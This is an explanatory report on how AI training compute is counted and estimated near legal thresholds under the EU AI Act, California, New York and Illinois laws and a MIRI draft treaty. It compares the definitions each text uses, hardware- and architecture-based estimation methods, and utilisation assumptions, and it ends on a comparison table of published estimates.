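# Measuring AI training compute near a legal threshold

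## Training compute and the laws that set a limit on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments in the European Union and the United States have used this number to decide which developers must file reports, publish safety plans or submit to audits. Some treaty drafters want to use it to decide which models nobody may train. The legal thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Developers have to calculate the total for each model themselves, because no instrument displays it. A regulator who doubts the result has to check it against records and hardware that mostly belong to the developer or to a cloud company.

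### What happens in a training run

An AI model of the kind these laws cover consists of parameters, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and an architecture, which determines how a computer combines those numbers with an input. Before training, the parameters are close to random and the output is gibberish. The developer splits a large body of text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and feeds them to the model in batches. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch through the parameters and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, it uses the prediction errors to calculate which small change to each parameter would have reduced them. It then makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. A large training run processes trillions of tokens.

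Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. One multiplication or one addition of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. In the standard design each token costs about two FLOP per parameter in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass, which gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

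Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, just over the European threshold. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. An estimate calculated from the size of the model and its data is called an architecture-based estimate.

The other way to estimate training compute starts from the chips. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; by the same analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example using the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion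 FLOP/s, so one chip running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Performing 10^25 FLOP in thirteen weeks would take about 4,100 such chips. Real runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If they achieve 40 percent of peak speed, the same job needs about 10,200 chips. That percentage is called utilisation, and a hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation.

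Developers first pre-train a model on a broad mass of data, which gives it general knowledge. Post-training follows, with methods such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of pre-training compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. They also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. Their percentages date from 2024, before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, and are too low for many recent models. How much post-training compute counts toward a legal threshold depends on the law.

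Once the model is in use, every answer it produces takes further forward passes. This is called inference, and for a popular model it can use far more compute in total than training did. Developers run inference on much the same chips as training, so an inspector can't conclude from busy chips alone that a training run is under way.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Most people who work on these rules would prefer to regulate models by what they can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts and calculate it before release, at little expense. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate exemption. And it roughly tracks capability. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, along fairly regular curves called scaling laws, and they tend to be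 better at practical tasks too. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider could confirm the amount of compute without learning a developer's secrets, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which largely serves the regulator's purpose. However, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms have been worth a doubling of the compute budget about every nine months, so a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to serve as a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention, and would leave most decisions about safety measures to closer tests.

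### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate and report | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a safety framework for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
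| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same, plus registration for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The European threshold is the lowest of these and carries the heaviest penalties. A provider whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Passing the threshold creates only a presumption about the model's status, which the provider can ask the Commission to reassess. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list the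 dates in the table and allow providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published when the Commission's powers took effect, reports that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, which matters because only the company can fully document its training compute.

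European lawmakers amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, mostly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems. The amendments did not roll back any rules that already applied, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the changes. The chapter on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year by then, so its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations remains in force.

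In the United States, the states now set the compute thresholds. California's SB 53 came first and defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois use the same definition (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which exceed that threshold and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company above the threshold has to do little more than publish a short transparency report and give notice of serious incidents.

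*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as one in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies then check the claims. It lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state faces as implementation begins. Public checking of those claims is still limited. When *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) surveyed the field in mid-November, SB 53 was the only law in operation that bound California's frontier developers, although Governor Newsom had asked state agencies in September for recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

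New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The text that the New York State Senate published sets the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. A person becomes a frontier developer on starting a run with the intention of using that much compute, so the threshold applies while the total is still a forecast. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state has opened registration, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day in January as New York's, but its requirements for safety frameworks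 and audits start a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

The federal government has meanwhile stopped using compute as a yardstick. President Biden's order of October 2023 made companies report on models above 10^26 operations and, separately, on computing clusters above a certain speed. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of 2 June 2026, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability, and participation is voluntary.

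Congress could still override the state thresholds. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). A Senate draft would also override them and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026). Both were still drafts when these reports were published, and New York has continued preparing for January.

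If the state laws survive, they will apply to more developers. Only a handful of models had passed 10^26 by July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Someone will have to calculate the training compute of each model, and some totals will be close to the threshold.

### Duties, caps and a halt

None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. A developer may train at 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP and only has to meet the duties that apply at that scale. A cap, by contrast, makes training above a threshold illegal. A halt goes further and bans either AI development in general or all training above a level far below what leading developers already use.

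The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until someone can do it safely. The outline of its draft treaty appears in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
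- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs a declaration and advance approval, and an international body monitors it and can pause it.
- Models from before the treaty stay in use, including those above 10^24, but nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training into a model.
- The parties can change the numbers and can make exceptions, for example for safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology.

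The 10^24 rule is worded as a cap, but it works as a halt because it is set so low, at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. MIRI estimates that a run of that size costs around a million dollars. It also estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so both would have been illegal. The team chose such low numbers because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. The 10^22 threshold triggers duties, as the European one does, but those duties are much stricter.

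### Declared and undeclared runs

Suppose a developer reports a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An inspector who doubts the report already knows which model to ask about, when the developer trained it and in which data centre, but still has to establish how much compute the run used. The true total might be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP if the developer assumed too low a utilisation or left out a stage of training. The inspector needs evidence good enough to tell those two figures apart, and the developer's own logs and bills normally provide it.

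An inspector looking for an undeclared run has no declaration to correct and no model, date or address, so the search has to begin with the chips: how many exist, who has them, and what they were doing. The result is a yes or a no, and its reliability depends on the amount of unaccounted compute, meaning chip capacity that no checked record explains. MIRI's treaty would monitor clusters down to the equivalent of 16 H100s (the H100 is the successor to the A100), though the team acknowledges that inspectors probably could not do this reliably. The team also acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000, which means that lowering the limit makes the search harder.

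Existing laws deal almost entirely with declared runs. In Europe, the provider notifies the Commission. In New York, a large developer files a disclosure statement and pays $1,000 for each day it fails to do so. The 2023 federal order also had a rule aimed at hardware, which covered large clusters, but that rule ended with the order. Relying on declarations is more reasonable for companies that sell their models, because a product on the open market is hard to hide even if its training compute is not public. Countries that sign a treaty because they distrust one another could not count on models being sold openly. A developer can also declare a run but leave out the part that took place at another site.

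Training runs of 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would produce nearly identical models, but in California only the developer of the larger run has duties, so the law depends on a good measurement to tell them apart. Under the halt in MIRI's treaty, which sets a limit at 10^24 FLOP, the difference wouldn't matter to an inspector who found either run, because both are about a hundred times too large. Precision still matters near the treaty's own limit, since a developer can declare 9 × 10^23 FLOP as easily as 9 × 10^25. But a halt depends far more on finding undeclared runs, and quite a small amount of unaccounted compute could be enough to train a forbidden model. A halt may therefore need as much precision as a threshold does, but in counting chips instead of operations.

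## What legal texts and guidance say must be counted

To determine whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, a developer first has to decide which operations to count. Pre-training clearly counts, but developers also run other models to write training examples, train further models to grade answers, abandon experiments halfway and test the finished model for weeks. Much of this work runs on the same kind of chips, and some of it uses a lot of compute. Two people with perfect logs can therefore reach different totals for the same model if they count different operations.

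The EU AI Act gives few details about what computation must be counted, because lawmakers left those to the Commission. The Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that this covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model).

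### The Commission's list

Under the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes compute that goes directly into updating the parameters and compute used to generate synthetic data, unless that data is public. The provider must also count the compute for synthetic samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because all 100 were needed to select the 10.

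A provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell from other public data;
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), which diagnose the model without improving it;
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards;
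- training the teacher in distillation, a method in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger one;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputing activations to save memory.

The last item, recomputing activations, can be one of the largest. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and calculate them again. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. The chips could then perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations for a model whose legal total is 9 × 10^24.

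Some of these exclusions produce odd results. If a developer discards 90 of 100 samples, all 100 count, but if it discards the whole batch as useless, the batch looks like a failed experiment and none of the samples count. Training a teacher model is excluded from the total, while running that teacher to write private training examples seems to fall under the rule on synthetic data. A developer can also lower its total by publishing its synthetic dataset, because the annex exempts public data regardless of who released it or when.

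The broad rule applies only to the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For that figure, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters, so one model can have two correct totals under the same law.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving typically doubles the operations per second. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 may finish training in half the time, but the total count stays the same.

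The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that uses another definition should expect to defend it.

### A narrower definition from the Commission's own experts

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, had commissioned outside experts to study the same question. Their study, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), proposes counting a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state. The study does not represent the Commission's position, although the Commission drew on advice from the JRC's pool of experts when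 it wrote the guidelines.

The second question addresses cases like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through possible continuations and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from the result. A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss more than 99 percent of this compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them.

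They apply the same reasoning to preference training, in which a developer collects pairs of better and worse answers and has a copy of the model calculate how likely it was to give each one. They exclude the compute used to produce the answers, because the answers could help train other models, but count the compute used to calculate the likelihoods, which no other model can use. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, the counted part of this stage comes to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original training.

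Ordinary synthetic data fails both tests. A developer can store it, sell it and use it to train any number of models, and the experts treat it much like text written by people. They also doubt that anyone could reliably count the compute used to generate it. UltraFeedback, a well-known collection of preference data, came from 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute use. The compute per kept example also varies, because a developer may generate 10 answers or 100 to keep one.

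The Commission's 100-sample rule adequately addresses the last objection when a developer generates its own data, because the developer can log every sample. It works less well for data bought from another company. The buyer may not know how many samples the seller discarded or how large the seller's model was, but the guidelines don't exempt purchased data, so the buyer has to estimate.

The experts also acknowledge that they must temper their advice because Recital 111 mentions synthetic data. A provider who has to comply today is safer following the Commission's version.

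Under the study's approach, providers also would not have to track in detail techniques that together use less than 20 percent of training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. The provider would make two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the architecture, and compare their average with the threshold. The main text uses the geometric mean, but the annex uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. With estimates of 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below. Few models will fall in so narrow a gap, but a legal text would have to specify which mean to use.

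The study's treatment of very short number formats is a more serious inconsistency. Its annex counts all operations equally, as the Commission does, but its main text suggests that the factor of six in the usual formula might drop to 0.16 for BitNet, a design with one-bit parameters. That figure comes from comparing energy use, which is about 38 times lower per operation in BitNet than in a 16-bit model. Using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. With this discount, a model could exceed 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the ordinary formula and still fall under the European threshold.

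### One model, two totals

In an invented example, a developer has logged every operation used to make a model exactly. Pre-training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement-learning updates took another 1 × 10^24. The developer also used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate training examples with an older model, and has kept those examples private.

| Activity | Compute (FLOP) | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
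|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 1 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^24 | Counts | Does not count |
| Total | | 1.05 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |

The model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold under the Commission's guidelines, so the developer has to notify the Commission. The JRC study's test puts it 10 percent below the threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk does not apply. The example contains no measurement error, so better instruments would not resolve the difference.

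Small changes to the scenario also change the totals. If the developer publishes the synthetic examples, the Commission's total also drops to 9 × 10^24, though the model is the same. If the new model had written the examples itself during training, with each batch tailored to its current weaknesses, the experts' test would include them and their total would rise to 1.05 × 10^25. An inspector would need to know which model wrote the data, when it was written, and who can download it, and chip logs alone would not provide that information.

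### What California and New York wrote into law

The American definitions are much shorter. California's *SB 53* (2025) counts "integer or floating-point operations" from the original training run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same words.

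The AI Act's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, but some chips and model designs do part of their arithmetic on integers. California's wording also refers to integers, so a developer there cannot lower its total by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

The American statutes, though, do not answer most of the questions on which the European texts differ. They do not mention synthetic data, teacher models, discarded experiments or recomputed activations, and they set no estimation method or margin of error. If every figure for the invented model were ten times larger, 9 × 10^25 FLOP would clearly count in California. Whether the remaining 1.5 × 10^25 would count depends on whether generating data is part of "the original training run". A developer could argue that the run starts when the model processes its first batch of data, and the state could reply that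 this run would not have happened without the generated data.

The version of New York's frontier AI law that lawmakers passed in 2025 covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model. Other models had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. The amended act dropped the distillation provision and the cost requirement, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. A distilled model is now a frontier model only if its own total exceeds 10^26 operations.

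By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definition. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether an outsider can verify it. These aims conflict. A count of parameter updates alone would be simple to forecast, but it would miss work that makes models more capable, and a fuller count requires records that only the developer has.

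### An industry standard and a stricter proposal

Some of the exclusions that the Commission adopted had already appeared in a 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The brief advised counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, and leaving out recomputed activations and discarded versions of a model. The Forum reasoned that recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable, and that the final model does not explicitly include anything from a discarded version. Developers could also use approximations, such as ignoring minor parts of the architecture, as long as these together changed the total by less than 5 percent.

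Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that such exclusions encourage developers to game the rules. They would count all the compute used to develop the final system, including data preparation, teacher models, abandoned branches and recomputation. Their main concern is distillation, and they cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, although V3 learned partly from R1's outputs.

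The effect on a total can be large. Suppose the older model that wrote the invented developer's private examples was a teacher that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Under the accounting Casper and colleagues propose, the new model's total would be at least 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP, 4.5 times the figure under the JRC study's test.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
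|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Counts only if it depends on the model's current state | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Does not count | Counts, unless the teacher was already openly available |
| Abandoned branches | Do not count | Do not count | Count |
| Recomputed activations | Do not count | No specific rule | Count |
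| Training purely for safety | Counts | Counts | Does not count, if the developer can justify it |

The Commission seems to have moved away from the stricter view. Casper and colleagues credited its draft with counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude the training of "parent models" used in distillation. This exclusion could be a sensible simplification or a loophole, depending on how developers use it. If one teacher serves ten students, adding all of its training compute to each student's total would count the same operations ten times. Erben and colleagues add that nobody has a reliable way to divide that compute by how much each student gained. But under a rule that ignores the teacher altogether, a company can put most of its compute into a model it never sells and keep the model it does sell under the threshold.

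Casper and colleagues would exempt compute used to produce freely available resources. A regulator could still count a resource that the same developer released within, say, the six months before the project began, to stop developers from publishing a dataset just to lower their total. The proposal would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that the law does not discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, arguing that safety and capability are hard to separate and that one often helps the other. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and would require a justification that auditors can check.

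Exemptions of any kind also make measurement harder. A count based on chips includes everything that ran on them, and when two processes share a chip, the standard readings cannot show how much each one used. According to Erben and colleagues, a provider might have to run counted and uncounted work on separate machines, which would be slower. They therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques. The Commission's guidelines contain six such exclusions, and a provider who relies on them needs internal records detailed enough to justify each subtraction.

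### The 30 percent tolerance

The Commission lets each provider choose how to estimate the compute it must count. The provider can work from the hardware, the architecture or another approach, provided that the result is, in its own best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". This margin was new in the final text. *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that the spring 2025 working paper allowed approximations without specifying a margin.

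The margin applies to the reported number, so a provider who reports 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP asserts that the true total lies between 1.4 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25. The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training has finished. The duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, so the margin does not move the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, even though an estimate close to 10^25 and the true total may fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

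The 30 percent margin also doesn't let a provider choose a narrower definition. For the invented model, the Commission's total is 17 percent higher than the JRC study's. A provider who left out the synthetic data and reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP would still be within 30 percent of the correct total, and a regulator who looked only at the number would find nothing wrong. But the provider would have ignored a category that the guidelines include, and for this model the omission decides whether the duties apply.

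This makes the documentation at least as important as the number. Providers have to record their assumptions, their estimation method and the associated uncertainties. Casper and colleagues would go further and require an itemised report that gives a description, a calculation and a total for each activity, and evidence for every exemption. A regulator could use this report to recalculate the total under a different definition without repeating the measurement, which a single figure with a margin of error does not allow.

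### When a developer has to notify

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this duty as one that can begin before training. Companies plan large runs and reserve chips for them in advance, so a provider should estimate the model's cumulative compute before the main pre-training run starts. The two-week period begins if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

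The developer of the invented model might have planned only the pre-training and the reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and correctly sent no notice. If it decided halfway through to generate the private examples as well, it would have to send notice within two weeks of learning that the new plan would cross the threshold, even if the model was not finished.

How early a developer can know this is partly guesswork, because companies rarely publish their planning. Erben and colleagues divide the process into six stages:

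| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate number of parameters, maximum available compute | Very high |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of data | Substantial |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Some |
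| Commitment of resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips | Low |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First readings of actual use | Low |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final use of compute | None, according to the study |

The experts recommend notification at the fourth stage, when the estimate is good and the developer has not yet spent most of the money, but this gives a regulator only days to prepare. In their summary, they suggest a first notice three to four weeks before training, which would be during the scaling experiments, then fuller reports after training and when the model is final.

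The last row of the table is too optimistic. Elsewhere, the study stresses that both estimation methods yield only approximations, even with full information. The stages also assume a single large run with a clear beginning and end. The study warns that continuous training and heavy post-training make those points less clear, and a developer who keeps adding reinforcement learning may have no single moment of commitment.

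The notice to the Commission must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The experts had suggested also asking for the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the planned duration and the basic architecture. The Commission could then have redone the calculation without first having to request those details.

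California and New York do not ask developers to report training compute. California's transparency report covers items such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. New York's disclosure statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, although the state office that receives it can demand more. A developer therefore decides privately whether its model stays below 10^26 operations, using a definition that it has largely had to fill in itself.

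## Comparisons of estimates: how far apart two figures for the same run lie

After settling which operations count, a developer still has to work out how many the chips performed. It can start from the hardware or from the model, and the two methods seldom give the same figure. Estimates of 3 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP are both above the European threshold of 10^25, so the difference between them has no effect under European law. But if one method gives 9 × 10^24 and the other 1.2 × 10^25, the choice of method decides whether the presumption of systemic risk applies.

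### Counting from the chips

The European Commission writes the hardware-based estimate as a product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

If the cluster grew or shrank during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If it had several types of chip, the developer uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

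Invoices, logs and datasheets supply the first three numbers. Utilisation is harder to establish. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the JRC, use a measure called model FLOP utilisation, which compares the tokens per second that a cluster processed with the most it could have processed, given the model and the chips:

utilisation = (FLOP per token × tokens) ÷ (chips × seconds × peak speed)

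The FLOP per token in this fraction come from the model's architecture. If a developer puts the resulting percentage back into the hardware formula, the number of chips, the seconds and the peak speed all cancel, leaving FLOP per token times tokens, which is the architecture-based estimate. The two figures then agree exactly, even if the count of FLOP per token is wrong. Comparing them is a real check only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as counters on the chips or typical values from other runs.

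### Counting from the model

Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are tables of numbers. The computer represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication, and the computer adds the product to a running sum, so the forward pass takes two FLOP per parameter per token.

For each matrix, the backward pass computes how the prediction error depends on the matrix's parameters, which is needed to adjust them, and how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, which is needed to continue the calculation in the previous layer. Each of these results takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, which uses two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass therefore uses four, and the two passes together use six, which is the factor in the rule of thumb.

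Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train only the rest. By the same derivation, each frozen parameter then requires four FLOP per token instead of six, because the computer doesn't need to calculate how the error depends on it.

Counting only the parameters in use matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Such a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them used for each token, would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Using the total parameter count would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fifteen times too high and well above the European threshold. The Commission's guidelines define the parameter count in the formula as the total, but they give the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

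Long texts cause a different problem. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a step called attention to compare each token with the earlier ones and blend in information from those that seem relevant. The factor of six leaves out these comparisons because they multiply tokens with tokens and involve no parameters. The compute they require grows with the length of the text.

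Attention adds a larger share of compute when the text is long relative to the model's width, d, which is the number of values that represent each token. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, so its matrices use 24d² FLOP per token in the forward pass. Attention adds about 4d FLOP for each earlier token, half for the comparison and half for the blending. In a text of L tokens, a token has L/2 earlier ones on average, so attention adds about 2Ld FLOP per token, or L/(12d) of the matrices' compute. The backward pass doubles both parts, so the share stays the same.

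Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published most of the details. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. About 95 percent of the training used texts of around 8,000 tokens, and the rest used texts of 131,000. The model has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4 percent to the shortcut's figure for the shorter texts and 67 percent for the longer ones. The weighted average is 7 percent, which explains the whole gap. If Meta had trained mainly on the longer texts, the shortcut's estimate would have left out about two fifths of the compute.

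Narrow models reach this point much sooner. With a width of 1,024 and texts of 4,096 tokens, attention already adds a third. The footnote in the Commission's guidelines on when the shortcut is safe compares the length of the text with the number of parameters, which seems to be a mistake, because the relevant quantity is the width. Taken literally, the footnote would allow the shortcut for a billion-parameter model that reads a hundred million tokens at once.

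*Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions caused by training, uses a baseline multiplier of 6 for language models and gives a range of 5 to 8. Using 8 instead of 6 would raise the estimated total by a third, slightly more than the Commission's 30 percent margin.

A more detailed count is not always more accurate. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on models trained on tables of data, reports that its software tool for counting FLOP had left out the attention products, and that the affected runs had to be recomputed. Under the formula the paper then adopted, a tool with this fault would miss about 40 percent of the computation in each layer for a model of width 200 and a table with 10 columns and 1,250 rows, 1,000 of them labelled.

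Specialists make mistakes of this kind too. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models, works through the layers of the original 2017 transformer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, while the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from one input. The transformer splits attention into 16 parallel parts, and the example counts 64 numbers per token as the input to each part, but each part takes all 1,024. Correcting this raises the detailed count to about 9.4 × 10^18.

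### What utilisation does to a total

Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for training language models between 20 and 60 percent, while Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent for large runs. An outsider might know the chips and running time of a training run exactly and assume a utilisation of 40 percent. The true total would then lie within 25 percent of the estimate if the narrower range is right, but could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the estimate if the wider one is. There is little data for making a better guess. Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models in an analysis of what drives the growth of training compute.

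The Commission's guidelines contain a case where this one assumption decides the result. "Model B" is an image generator that took 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 percent:

200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission assumes a utilisation of 50 percent and rounds its estimate to 10^23, which is also its threshold for general-purpose models. At 40 percent, the total is 0.86 × 10^23, and the model falls below the threshold, which it would reach at 46 percent. The guidelines cite the model's documentation for the chip-hours but give no source for the 50 percent, which is at the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

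Two developers have since published training compute estimates for their own models under the European rules. One measured values above the usual assumptions, and the other measured values below them.

| Run | Chip-hours | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, as the Commission calculates it | 200,000 (A100) | 50%, assumed | 1.08 × 10^23 |
| Model B, with a lower assumption | 200,000 (A100) | 40%, assumed | 0.86 × 10^23 |
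| EngGPT2 | 250,000 (mostly A100) | About 20%, from measured speeds | 0.57 × 10^23 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large, uniform assumption | 88,000 (B200) | 30%, assumed | About 2.1 × 10^23 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large, stage by stage | 88,000 (B200) | About 65% on average | 4.6 × 10^23 |

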